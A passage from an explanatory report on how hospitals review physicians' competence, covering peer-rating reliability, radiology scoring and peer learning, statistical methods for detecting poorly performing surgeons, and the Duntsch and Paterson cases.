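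A reliable result requires ratings from 5 fellow physicians, 5 co-workers and 11 patients, according to the study. "Reliable" here means a coefficient of at least 0.70, so about 70% of the variation in average scores reflects real differences between physicians and the rest comes from differences between raters.

These numbers are probably too low. Overeem and colleagues assumed that reliability rises in proportion to the number of raters, whereas the standard formula is:

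reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + residual variance ÷ number of raters)

The study reports a true variance of 0.06 and a residual variance of 0.42 for ratings by fellow physicians, so the formula gives a reliability of only about 0.42 with five raters. Reaching 0.70 would take about 17 fellow physicians, and the same calculation gives 7 co-workers and 27 patients. The corresponding numbers in earlier Canadian research, which the study cites, were 8, 7 and 25.

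Even with enough raters, the scores may not identify a poor performer. Fellow physicians gave average marks between 7.67 and 8.69 out of 9 on every item, and no physician fell below the study's standard of 6. The participants had volunteered and nominated their own raters, so they may have been better than average or chosen friendly colleagues. Members of the same physician group also rated each other slightly higher. Overeem and colleagues didn't test whether the questionnaires could detect substandard physicians and considered that use undesirable. They designed the system to help physicians improve, with a mentor to discuss the results.

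### Radiology's experience with scores

Radiology has tested scored peer review on a larger scale than most specialties have, because its work leaves a permanent image that a second physician can read. The American College of Radiology (ACR) introduced RADPEER in 2002, and physicians had completed 41 million reviews by the time *Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later* was published. The ACR required some form of peer review for accreditation in CT, MRI and several other kinds of imaging, according to its *RADPEER* (2019), and RADPEER was one way to comply.

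The system fits into ordinary work because a radiologist reading a new scan often compares it with an older one of the same patient, and can then score the earlier reading. A score of 1 means the radiologist agrees with that reading. On the current scale, a 2 means the first radiologist missed something that was easy to miss, and a 3 means they missed something most radiologists should have caught. The letter "b" marks a discrepancy that mattered clinically. Older versions of the scale also had a 4.

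RADPEER recorded very few errors. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Siminoski and Davis, 2016) reports on 66 radiologists in a large private practice. In 29,044 reviews, reviewers recorded a discrepancy in 0.69% of cases and a clinically significant one in 0.42%, or about 120 cases. *Transitioning to Peer Learning* (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network of hospitals and clinics where reviewers using a similar scoring system recorded five significant discrepancies in all of 2018.

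In some blinded studies, by contrast, radiologists reading the same images have disagreed in 30% of cases or more, according to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*. Part of the gap comes from the choice of images. Most disagreements concern something the first reader missed, and a random sample of everyday scans includes many normal ones with nothing to miss. Research studies use more abnormal scans and also record a wider range of findings.

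Reviewers may also be reluctant to criticize their colleagues. In the network that Lee and colleagues describe, the reviewer and the original reader could identify each other. Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization* quotes Cindy Lee, a radiologist at NYU, and her coauthors, who wrote that radiologists find scoring "awkward, anxiety-provoking, damaging to personal relationships."

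High scores had to pass another check before they counted. ACR's *User Guide Admin* explains that the software holds back any case scored 2b or higher so that the department's chair or quality committee can review it before submission. At Lee and colleagues' network, the original reader heard about a discrepancy only after a committee of department leaders agreed that it existed. Such a check protects radiologists from unfair scores, but it also lets a department remove embarrassing ones.

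In O'Keeffe and colleagues' practice, 94% of radiologists thought peer review was worthwhile and 90% thought their own scores were appropriate. But almost all of those scores were 1s, so few radiologists had much reason to object.

### The move to peer learning

Many departments have replaced scoring with peer learning, in which radiologists share instructive cases and discuss them as a group. In *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, Donnelly, Larson and colleagues (2018) describe how it works at their four practices. Radiologists submit cases from their daily work instead of waiting for a random sample. They label each one a "learning opportunity" or a "great call," meaning a correct finding that another radiologist could easily have missed. The original reader gets confidential feedback, and the group discusses the most useful cases at a conference with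 the names removed.

Lee and colleagues' network switched in January 2019 and collected 416 cases that year, compared with five discrepancies the year before. The counts overstate the change, because about 35% of the new cases were great calls and the rest included errors of any importance, whereas the earlier five were all clinically significant and confirmed by a committee. Even so, the radiologists were willing to submit far more errors once reviews were no longer scored. Of the 22 who answered a survey, 17 said the new system gave them more opportunity to learn, although 9 found the old one easier to use.

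By early 2022, peer learning had become common. Sharpe, Tarrant and colleagues (2023), in *Current State of Peer Learning in Radiology*, surveyed ACR members and found that 53% of respondents used it and 29% didn't. But only 6% of those invited replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

### Can the same review teach and judge?

Donnelly and colleagues argued in 2018 that hospitals need both a coach and a judge but shouldn't combine them, because physicians will hide their mistakes from a coach who can also end their careers. In their experience, scoring also hindered learning, because meetings turned into arguments about whether an error deserved a 2 or a 3, which left little time to discuss preventing it. They knew of no evidence that numeric scores helped anyone improve.

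The children's hospital that Sandborg and colleagues describe separates learning from cases and judging individual competence in every specialty. Its learning committees review about 207 cases a year, looking for weaknesses in teamwork and systems without blaming individuals. Two to four times a year, a committee notices a possible problem with a practitioner's competence and passes the question to a separate panel of medical staff leaders and experts in the field. In a survey, members of the learning committees rated the process 4.2 out of 5 for being nonpunitive. The survey didn't include the practitioners whose competence had been questioned.

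The argument for keeping scores is that the Joint Commission requires ongoing review to support the hospital's decision on each privilege. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that peer learning can't supply an error rate for that decision, because radiologists choose which cases to submit. A radiologist with ten submitted errors may be careless or may just have attentive colleagues.

Departments that use peer learning therefore need another measure for their ongoing reviews. Lee and colleagues' network checks whether each radiologist submits the minimum number of cases and attends the conferences. The Joint Commission accepts qualitative data, and Lee and colleagues believe this check meets its requirements. Donnelly and colleagues also recommend measuring participation, and they want hospitals to exclude individual error rates from ongoing review. But attendance is an activity indicator. A radiologist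 who misses tumors can attend every conference, and a hospital couldn't use his attendance record to justify revoking a privilege.

Supporters of peer learning have a partial answer. Donnelly and colleagues would keep focused review, entirely separate from peer learning, for any radiologist who attracts complaints, worries colleagues or misses too many diagnoses. They consider it important for protecting patients from physicians who are ill, abusing substances or losing their knowledge. But someone has to notice the problem first. A department that no longer samples a radiologist's work depends on complaints and chance discoveries, which ongoing review was meant to supplement.

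Better statistics might make scores more useful. In *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 radiologists who each misread 17% of scans. Using a single reviewer per scan overstated the radiologists' error rates by about 9 percentage points, because the reviewers also made mistakes and the calculation counted every disagreement as the original reader's error. Real RADPEER scores probably understate error rates, because real reviewers, unlike the simulated ones, have colleagues they may not want to offend.

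In the proposed correction, three reviewers first read the same 300 scans to measure how often they disagree and to estimate how likely a reviewer is to be right when he disputes a reading. One reviewer then checks 81 scans from each radiologist, and the hospital adjusts the results by that probability. In the simulation, this reduced the typical error to less than 1 percentage point, but the estimate for an individual radiologist could be about 5 points too high or too low. The 100 simulated radiologists were all equally good, so the test didn't show whether the method can pick out a bad one. Most of the authors worked for Covera Health, a private company.

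A hospital could run both systems and keep their data separate. Radiologists would submit instructive cases for learning, and outside reviewers who don't know the original reader would score a small random sample for decisions about privileges. Some of Donnelly and colleagues' own practices had dropped random sampling or were thinking of doing so, because it took a lot of time and found few serious errors. Others valued it for catching habits such as recommending inappropriate follow-up scans.

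According to ACR's *RADPEER*, a replacement called RADPEER QI will offer both scored review and peer learning on a single platform. This would be convenient, but departments would need to keep the two sets of records separate. Otherwise, radiologists may again hesitate to submit a colleague's mistake to a system that also holds the colleague's scores.

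## Can the data tell a poor performer from an unlucky one?

Deaths are easier to count than misread scans, and reviewers seldom disagree about whether a patient died. But the number of deaths in a year depends partly on chance, so a good surgeon can lose several patients while a poor one loses none. A hospital that acts on these counts needs to know how often luck alone would produce them.

### One surgeon, 100 operations

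Suppose a surgeon does 100 operations a year on patients who each have a 2% risk of dying. The hospital expects two deaths and starts a focused review at five. If the deaths are independent of each other, the chance of exactly k deaths in n operations with risk p is:

P(k) = n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

With n = 100 and p = 0.02, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four deaths are 13.3%, 27.1%, 27.3%, 18.2% and 9.0%. These add up to 94.9%, leaving a 5.1% chance of five or more. This is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the hospital flags a surgeon who is performing exactly as expected.

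Suppose instead that her true death rate is 4%, twice what it should be. The same calculation gives her a 62.9% chance of not being flagged, so the hospital would flag her only 37.1% of the time. That 37.1% is the test's power, or its chance of detecting a problem that exists. The hospital can raise the power by flagging surgeons after fewer deaths, but it will then also flag more good surgeons.

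| Flag at | Chance of flagging a surgeon at 2% | Chance of flagging a surgeon at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 deaths | 32% | 77% |
| 4 deaths | 14% | 57% |
| 5 deaths | 5% | 37% |
| 6 deaths | 1.5% | 21% |
| 7 deaths | 0.4% | 11% |

Repeating the check every year also increases the chance of flagging both good and poor surgeons at least once. With the threshold at five deaths, a surgeon with a 2% death rate has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. A surgeon with a 4% death rate still has a 25% chance of passing three annual checks in a row.

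The hospital can reduce both errors at once only by getting more information. With 1,000 operations, it expects 20 deaths and can flag a surgeon at 28, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5.1%. A surgeon with a 4% death rate would average 40 deaths and reach 28 about 98% of the time. Very few surgeons do 1,000 similar operations in a year, but the copies of an AI agent might together handle that many cases in a day.

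### Few surgeons operate often enough

*Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2013) summarizes a *Lancet* study by Kate Walker and colleagues. The study compared the number of operations needed to detect poor performance with the number that surgeons in English public hospitals actually did. Over three years, about three-quarters of surgeons did enough heart or hip fracture operations, but only 17% did enough bowel cancer operations and 9% did enough operations to remove the esophagus or stomach. With five years of data, the last two figures rose to about a third.

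A typical bowel cancer surgeon did about 10 of these operations a year. Identifying even six out of ten poor performers would require ten times as many.

Pooling more years of data doesn't allow for changes in a surgeon's skill, as Healio (2013) noted in its coverage of the study. If a surgeon was good for four years and then declined, her five-year average will still look respectable.

Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, did a similar calculation for the death rates that Britain publishes for individual surgeons. For colon cancer, the median surgeon had done 55 operations in three years, and 3% of patients nationally died within 90 days. With 55 operations, the chance of detecting a surgeon with triple the national death rate was only about 20%. Raising that chance to 90% would take more than 200 operations.

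The 20% figure depends partly on a strict limit, which works out to seven deaths in 55 operations. A surgeon with the normal 3% death rate would reach that limit only about 0.1% of the time. Flagging surgeons at five deaths would catch 56% of those whose rate had tripled, but it would also flag 2.4% of those with the normal rate. It would still miss about three-quarters of surgeons whose rate had doubled.

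For safer operations, there is no practical way to tell a poor performer from an unlucky one. Fewer than one in a thousand patients die after thyroid surgery, and Harrison and colleagues concluded that a surgeon would be unlikely to do enough of these operations in a career to reveal even a fivefold increase in the death rate. They noted that all but one of the surgeons in the published data had "acceptable" results, and warned against treating this as reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

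More common outcomes are more informative. Serious complications affect about 10% of surgical patients, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* by Cordier, Prieur and Duclos. If a hospital flags surgeons who have 16 or more serious complications in 100 operations, it would wrongly flag 4% of surgeons with the normal rate and catch 87% of those with double that rate. But someone has to decide what counts as a serious complication, which brings back some of the disagreement between reviewers.

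Even detailed records of complications may not distinguish individual physicians. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, a research review, describes an analysis of 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois hospitals in which the median reliability of outcome measures was 0.1, far below the 0.70 minimum used in the Dutch study of colleagues' ratings. Walker's team recommended reporting results for the surgical team or the hospital when individual surgeons' case numbers are low. This makes the figures more reliable, but a hospital can't use a team's average to decide whether one member should keep a privilege.

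### What a clean record proves

Many practitioners have no deaths in the period under review. How reassuring that is depends on how many cases they handled. By the rule of three, if no events occur in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

The rule comes from asking which event rate would make a clean record just barely plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

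(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations could therefore have a true death rate of up to about 3%, above the 2% the hospital expects. The hospital would need to see about 150 operations without a death to rule out a rate above 2% with this much confidence. The same limit applies to other work with a clean record, including prescriptions by the AI system that Utah reviewed in stages.

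If none of Dr. Hale's first 18 robotic patients died, her death rate could still be as high as 15%. (The rule gives 17% because it is only approximate for small numbers.) After her five proctored operations, the upper limit would have been 45%. The hospital could learn almost nothing about her death rate from those five outcomes, so it had to rely on the proctor, who could spot poor camera control or tissue handling even when the patient recovered.

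### Adjusting for the patients

So far, we have assumed that every patient has the same risk. But a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will lose more patients, so a fair comparison requires case-mix adjustment. The hospital estimates each patient's risk of death from facts known before the operation, such as age and kidney function, and adds up the risks to get an expected number of deaths. If 50 patients have a 1% risk and 50 have a 5% risk, the expected number is three.

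Adjusting for patients' risk can change the conclusion. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000), Steiner, Cook and colleagues analyzed 6,994 heart operations at a British center. They estimated risk with the Parsonnet score, a standard scale for heart surgery patients, and got estimates from 2.5% to 86%. Without adjustment, the center's trainee surgeons seemed to be outperforming their colleagues, and one experienced surgeon seemed to be doing much worse. After adjustment, which accounted for the trainees' easier patients, all of them were performing about as expected.

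The University of Iowa's anesthesia department tested two measures for its ongoing reviews in 63,913 cases. One was whether the anesthesiologist had recorded the patient's blood pressure no later than five minutes after starting general anesthesia. Anesthesiologists often put small children to sleep with gas before attaching the monitors, so those who mostly treated children looked careless. A simple comparison flagged all nine of them in at least four of five six-month periods. In the last period, the department's statistical model identified two outliers before it was adjusted for patients' ages and two different people afterward.

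Risk adjustment works only for risks that someone has recorded accurately. Steiner and colleagues point out that the Parsonnet score omits lung disease and the technical difficulty of a patient's coronary arteries. Surgeons could estimate these themselves, but a surgeon who routinely overestimated them would seem to do better than predicted.

A surgeon's record may also include bad results that someone else caused. At the heart center, if a trainee got into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior's. This made trainees look better and their supervisors worse, and accurate estimates of the patients' risks could not correct it. A patient can die because of poor care before or after the operation, so Steiner and colleagues want an independent clinician to examine the deaths that triggered any alarm.

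Surgeons don't seem to trust risk adjustment to protect them. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a New York survey in which 66% of heart surgeons said they would be less likely to accept a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. Only the bypass patient's outcome would count in public reports. Confidential hospital reviews may put less pressure on surgeons, but the possibility of losing privileges is also a strong reason to avoid risky patients.

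### Pulling extreme results toward the average

Suppose one surgeon has one death in 10 operations and another has 50 in 1,000. The first has the higher death rate, at 10% against 5%, but the evidence against the second is much stronger. Bayesian shrinkage allows for this by combining each surgeon's own results with what is known about surgeons in general:

estimated rate = (own deaths + m × average rate) ÷ (own operations + m)

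The number m sets how strongly the estimate leans toward the average, and it should be larger when surgeons differ little from each other. With an average rate of 2% and m = 200, the results are:

| Deaths and operations | Raw rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 2.4% |
| 5 in 100 | 5% | 3.0% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 5% | 4.5% |

The Iowa department used a more elaborate version of this method, which adjusted for case mix. On average, it flagged 2.4% of anesthesiologists in each period for blood pressure and none for the second measure, a timely reading of blood oxygen. A simpler method from another hospital flagged 29% and 40%, respectively.

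This comparison overstates the advantage of the Bayesian method, because the simpler method was badly designed. It flagged anyone whose rate of late or missing blood pressure readings exceeded 5.49%, just above the department's average of 5.35%, and ignored how many cases each person had done. An ordinary test that allowed for the number of cases would probably have flagged fewer people. The department also had no independent evidence of who was careless, so it couldn't check whether the Bayesian method had flagged the right people.

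Shrinkage also makes it hard to flag a surgeon with few cases, because it pulls her estimate toward the average. This is fair to an unlucky surgeon, but it happens to a dangerous one too, so the hospital shouldn't treat an estimate near the average as evidence that a surgeon with few cases is safe.

The same reasoning explains why a focused review can appear to work when it has done nothing. If a surgeon with a true rate of 2% has five deaths in one year, she should expect two the next year whether or not anyone intervenes, an effect called regression to the mean. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of the reverse, in which a low count was followed by higher ones. An English hospital trust had 37 cases of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, in one year and 23 in the next. The government used the 23 cases as the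 baseline for the trust's targets, which the trust missed with 40, 41 and 38 cases over the following three years.

### Monitoring case by case

A hospital that updates a running score after each of a surgeon's patients may detect worsening results months earlier than one that waits for an annual total. The best-known method is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which manufacturers first used to detect small, persistent faults in production.

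In Steiner and colleagues' version, each patient's outcome adds to or subtracts from the score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + W)

The weight W compares how well two hypotheses explain the outcome: that the surgeon is performing as expected, or that her patients' odds of death have doubled. (The odds are the chance of death divided by the chance of survival.) If a patient's expected risk is p, then:

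- W = ln(2 ÷ (1 + p)) if the patient dies
- W = −ln(1 + p) if the patient survives

Here is the score for six patients in a row:

| Patient | Expected risk | Outcome | W | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Survives | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | Dies | +0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20% | Survives | −0.18 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 30% | Dies | +0.43 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 2% | Survives | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 10% | Dies | +0.60 | 1.50 |

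A low-risk patient's death adds more to the score than a high-risk patient's, because it is less expected. The score never falls below zero, so a surgeon's good year can't hide a bad run later.

The chart signals when the score reaches a preset limit. Steiner and colleagues used 4.5, so the surgeon in the table is still far from an alarm after three deaths in six operations. At their center, this limit would produce a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would signal after an average of 215 patients. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

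Although continuous monitoring makes better use of the data, it is still slow when a surgeon has few cases. The whole center treated 215 patients in only a few months, but a surgeon who does 100 operations a year would need more than two years to treat that many. If her patients have only a 2% risk, the average delay with the same limit is roughly 500 operations, or five years.

Steiner and colleagues' chart still does better than some alternatives. They compared it with a simpler chart that adds up observed minus expected deaths. At the same false-alarm rate, the simpler chart took 485 patients to detect doubled odds of death. Woodall and Steiner add in *Debate* that pooling results over a period before comparing surgeons can delay detection.

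A sensitive chart can be hard to interpret. Cordier and colleagues monitored 45 surgeons in Lyon for major complications and deaths. One surgeon's 145 operations over 14 months produced two signals of deterioration and three of improvement. Overall, the surgeon had 2.5 fewer adverse events than expected. The surgeon's performance may really have fluctuated, but some of the signals may have been noise. A hospital that restricted privileges at the first signal of deterioration would have restricted this surgeon, whose overall results were slightly better than predicted.

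### Testing until there is a decision

The sequential probability ratio test uses the same kind of score without the floor at zero. It has two limits. If the score reaches the upper one, the test concludes in favor of the worse rate, and if it reaches the lower one, in favor of the acceptable rate. Between them, monitoring continues. If α is the tolerated chance of a false alarm and β the tolerated chance of missing a real problem, the limits are approximately:

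- upper limit = ln((1 − β) ÷ α)
- lower limit = ln(β ÷ (1 − α))

With α = 5% and β = 20%, the limits are 2.77 and −1.56.

*Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied this test to 371 heart transplants at St George's Hospital in London, to decide whether the death rate was 15% or 20%. Each death adds ln(0.20 ÷ 0.15) = 0.288 to the score, and each survival subtracts 0.061. The test signaled at operation 56, which implies 18 deaths and 38 survivals by then. That gives a score of 18 × 0.288 − 38 × 0.061 = 2.87, just above the limit.

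The hospital had suspended transplants in 2000 because of concern that more patients were dying than before. Newspapers reported particular concern that eight of the last ten patients had died. Poloniecki and colleagues counted five deaths within 30 days among those ten. They applied seven statistical tests to the whole series, and by the end of the series three indicated a high death rate and four didn't.

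Those tests had very different false-alarm rates. One, an ordinary significance test, had a 5% rate when used once, but repeating it after every operation raised the rate to 17%. Poloniecki and colleagues also warned that nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate if the hospital chooses its test after seeing the bad results. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to set their triggers in advance.

### Bristol and Shipman

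Two British scandals provided a test of whether such monitoring could have saved lives. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered more than 200 of his patients before his arrest in 1998.

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied the sequential test to both sets of records. The Bristol records used in the paper run to 1995, but the test could have raised an alarm after the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published. The timing shows how much a hospital depends on outside figures to know what death rate to expect.

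The alarm for Shipman would have come at the end of 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and on which doctors' patients were used for comparison. About 195 of his 260 confirmed or probable killings came after the earlier date, and the later date was only a year before his arrest.

The researchers got both results in hindsight, knowing whom they were looking for. As a partial check, they ran the test on a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant deviation. But Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) point out in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that Shipman was detectable only in theory, because no one had data on the death rates of individual family doctors.

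### Testing hundreds of practitioners at once

A test that works well for one suspected poor performer can flag mostly good surgeons when a hospital applies it to everyone. Suppose a hospital has 200 surgeons who each do 100 operations a year, and that 190 have a true death rate of 2% and ten have a rate of 4%. If it flags everyone with five or more deaths in a year, it should expect to flag about ten of the good surgeons and four of the poor ones, so more than 70% of those flagged would be performing normally.

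This percentage is the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. Raising the threshold to seven deaths would cut it to about 42%, but the hospital would then catch only one of the ten poor surgeons.

Researchers at Imperial College London tested whether CUSUM charts could detect a doctor like Shipman. According to *Following Shipman* (2003), 33 of 1,009 family doctors, including Shipman, crossed an alarm threshold designed for 97% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. Spiegelhalter and Best show a version of the analysis in which only 12 doctors set off the alarm, again including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

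At the pilot's rates, the two versions would have flagged roughly 900 and 300 of the about 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales. Even the second version would have meant investigating hundreds of doctors, nearly all innocent, in the hope of finding one murderer. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the charts for screening and following up in several cautious stages.

England's healthcare regulator has tried to tell poorly performing hospitals from unlucky ones, as Spiegelhalter and colleagues' 2012 paper describes. The regulator could run about 200,000 CUSUM charts at once, covering some 1,200 patient groups at 160 hospital trusts, though it combined some of the smaller groups. To keep false discoveries below about 10%, it set the alert threshold at a result that chance would produce about once in a thousand times. This produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

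Staff first checked each alert for recording errors and unusual patients. In the year to July 2008, they raised 42 of 85 alerts with the hospitals. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts they handled led to a plan to improve care.

One trust, Mid Staffordshire, had been setting off alerts since mid-2007. It repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 and found that the excess deaths were real.

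## Why have reviews failed to stop dangerous physicians?

Other doctors recognized that the surgeons Christopher Duntsch and Ian Paterson were dangerous, but hospitals did too little in response to their warnings. Duntsch, a neurosurgeon in Dallas, operated on 37 patients in about two years, and 33 of them were injured during or after surgery, according to ProPublica. Hospitals need statistics when they can't tell whether a surgeon is poor or just unlucky, but they didn't need them in his case. Paterson, an English breast surgeon, kept operating for eight years after a colleague first warned that his technique put women at risk.

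### Christopher Duntsch

A neurosurgery resident typically performs about 1,000 operations in training. Duntsch had performed fewer than 100 by the end of his residency and fellowship, according to records that Dallas prosecutors collected years later. Frederick Boop, chief of neurosurgery at the hospital where Duntsch trained, also knew of a complaint that Duntsch took drugs before seeing patients. Boop later told a Texas doctor that Duntsch had avoided a drug test and then entered a program for impaired physicians.

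Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano, near Dallas, nevertheless received glowing references. Boop rated Duntsch's skills as good or excellent. A second supervisor, an old family friend who had invested in Duntsch's stem cell company, praised his work ethic. Baylor would have learned more from a log of his operations than from either reference. The hospital granted him privileges in the summer of 2011, or in November, according to the Texas Observer's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*.

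On December 30, the surgeon assisting Duntsch became so alarmed that he either grabbed the scalpel or blocked the incision (he couldn't remember which), then left the room and vowed never to work with Duntsch again. Twelve days later another assisting surgeon, Randall Kirby, argued with Duntsch over his technique, offered to take over, and also walked out. Both patients have lasting damage. Focused review of a new privilege should catch problems like these, but ProPublica mentions no review of Duntsch's surgery at this point.

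In February 2012 Duntsch operated on a friend, Jerry Summers, who woke up unable to move from the neck down. Summers told nurses that the two of them had taken cocaine the night before, a story he later admitted making up. Baylor ordered a drug test and a psychological evaluation to check whether Duntsch was fit to work, but apparently did not assess his surgical skill. After three weeks it let him operate again, telling him to stick to relatively minor procedures. His next patient, a schoolteacher named Kellie Martin, bled to death after he cut a major blood vessel.

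Baylor then reviewed his cases and decided that he had to leave. It let him resign on April 20 instead of revoking his privileges, and gave him a letter that lawyers had negotiated. The letter stated that all concerns about him were closed and that his privileges had never been restricted, even though he had been told to do only minor procedures.

Baylor didn't report him to the National Practitioner Data Bank. ProPublica writes that it didn't have to, because he had left voluntarily and his leave had lasted less than 31 days. But a hospital must also report a physician who resigns while under investigation, so Baylor may have had to report him if its review counted as an investigation and was still open when he resigned. Texas health authorities fined the hospital $100,000 in 2014 after looking into its failure to report, then withdrew the fine a year later and wouldn't explain why.

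Duntsch's next hospital, Dallas Medical Center, gave him temporary privileges before it had finished checking his references. On July 24, 2012, he operated on Floella Brown, who bled heavily and lost consciousness the next morning. While she was in intensive care, he operated on Mary Efurd, cutting away a nerve root and driving a screw into her spinal canal. During that operation he demanded to open Brown's skull to relieve the pressure on her brain. The limits on his privileges helped here. Robert Ippolito, a surgeon at the hospital, testified that Duntsch had no privileges for that procedure and that the hospital had no equipment for it (*Ippolito Robert MD Testimony*). Brown died after her family withdrew life support. Within days the hospital told Duntsch he would not operate there again, but it too let him resign and sent no report.

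That same summer, Methodist Hospital in McKinney turned him down because of his substandard care at Baylor, which Dallas Medical Center hadn't waited to find out about. Hospitals have 30 days to report a denial to the NPDB, but Methodist's report is dated January 2013, about six months after it turned him down. In the meantime he found work at an outpatient surgery center, where he cut a patient's vocal cords and an artery.

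The report didn't keep him out of University General Hospital, which was introducing him as its new specialist by May 2013. Hospitals must query the data bank about every applicant. Unless University General had checked before January, it either skipped the query or hired him despite the answer.

The state medical board had been investigating Duntsch since the summer of 2012, after complaints from Kirby and others. Its lawyers wouldn't support suspending his license during the investigation. The board's head later said that complications are common in neurosurgery and that members found it hard to believe a newly trained surgeon could be so unskilled. The board suspended Duntsch in June 2013, after he had maimed one more patient, Jeff Glidewell, and a television reporter had begun asking questions. In 2017 a jury convicted him of injuring Efurd, and he received a life sentence.

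### Ian Paterson

Paterson's managers ordered several reviews of his work, and he kept operating during all of them. He worked at Solihull Hospital, part of the Heart of England trust in the National Health Service (NHS), and treated private patients at two hospitals that the company Spire took over in 2007. English private hospitals grant "practising privileges," which resemble American clinical privileges. Some of his mastectomies left breast tissue behind, which raised the risk that cancer would return. In private practice, he also operated on patients who didn't need surgery.

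The Paterson Inquiry's *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Issues raised by Paterson* (2020) gives the following sequence:

| Date | What reviewers or managers knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | He had exposed a patient to harm at an earlier hospital | The hospital suspended him, then had his surgery supervised for a time |
| 2003–04 | An oncologist warned that he was leaving tissue behind | A senior clinician investigated, but the trust didn't act on all of his findings |
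| 2007 | A new breast surgeon and two oncologists raised concerns, and six colleagues wrote to the chief executive | The trust ordered two more investigations and told him to stop the incomplete mastectomies |
| January 2008 | Spire learned of the trust's restrictions | Spire's manager got Paterson to agree to the same limits there |
| 2008 | An outside surgeon watched five operations and reported haste, poor attention to sterility and doubts about completeness | The trust did little about it, as far as that surgeon could tell |
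| July 2009 | The trust told Spire that his cancer recurrence rates were normal | Spire investigated no further |
| 2011 | An oncologist approached the new chief executive in a car park, and former patients complained | The trust suspended him in May, and Spire stopped all his surgery in June |

The Inquiry concluded that Paterson could have been stopped in 2003 and should have been in 2007. Two of the later reviews were weak tests. The visiting surgeon saw none of the incomplete mastectomies the trust had banned, but Paterson knew he was being watched. The normal recurrence rate in 2009 offered limited reassurance because breast cancer can take years to return.

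The other reviews did find problems, but managers treated each as a separate incident and didn't always brief their successors. One witness said that by 2007 the earlier concerns had dropped out of the trust's "corporate memory." The chief executive who finally suspended Paterson had heard only that there had been issues with a surgeon and that things had since calmed down. The trust also handled the complaints as a personnel matter. This entitled Paterson to confidentiality, so his patients didn't know that anyone doubted the safety of his operations.

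Paterson was harder to stop because he split his work between two institutions. At the NHS hospital, oncologists and other specialists discussed his patients at team meetings, where some of them noticed the leftover tissue. Several witnesses said the meetings at Spire often consisted of Paterson and his nurse, though he denies this. Some of the consultants who complained about him at the trust also worked at Spire, but they didn't tell its managers until he had been suspended. One assumed that the trust was keeping Spire informed. Spire left the investigation to the trust because Paterson did most of his work there.

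Paterson had treated 11,000 patients at the two Solihull hospitals, according to BBC News' *Ian Paterson*. In 2017 a jury convicted him of wounding ten private patients, and he is serving 20 years. BBC News' *New inquests open into jailed surgeon's patients* reports 65 inquests into the deaths of people he treated. The inquests were still going on in March 2026, according to Church Court Chambers' *Caroline Skeet and Emma Richards instructed in Ian Paterson inquests* (2026).

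### Incentives to stay quiet

A hospital that removes a surgeon loses money immediately. ProPublica cites an estimate that the average neurosurgeon brings a hospital $2.4 million a year. Two family doctors told the Paterson Inquiry that in 2008 a Spire manager had refused to suspend Paterson because he earned the hospital too much. The manager denied it, and the Inquiry couldn't establish who was right.

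A surgeon may also sue a hospital that acts against him. Kay Van Wey, a lawyer who represented 14 of Duntsch's patients, told ProPublica that hospitals let doctors resign because a doctor who can't get work elsewhere could claim years of lost income. A Heart of England doctor recalled the chief executive saying that the trust hadn't suspended Paterson because its lawyers feared he would claim lost private earnings if the evidence fell short.

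Lawsuits by patients should give hospitals a reason to stop dangerous physicians, as the *Darling* judgment did in Illinois. But Texas has capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000 in most malpractice cases since 2003, and several of Duntsch's patients had trouble finding a lawyer. A hospital that lets a dangerous surgeon leave quietly therefore avoids most of the consequences, which fall on the next hospital's patients.

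Working relationships can discourage reviewers from criticizing colleagues. At the children's hospital that separated learning from judgment, Sandborg and colleagues found that reviewers under the old system had been reluctant to attribute errors to people in their own specialty, probably because they had to keep working together. Competitors and business partners may not be impartial either. Spire relied on a committee of consultants to advise each hospital's manager about other consultants. A senior Spire manager told the Inquiry that the committee's chairman was unpaid, probably one of the hospital's high earners, and "either positively or negatively conflicted" about everyone he oversaw.

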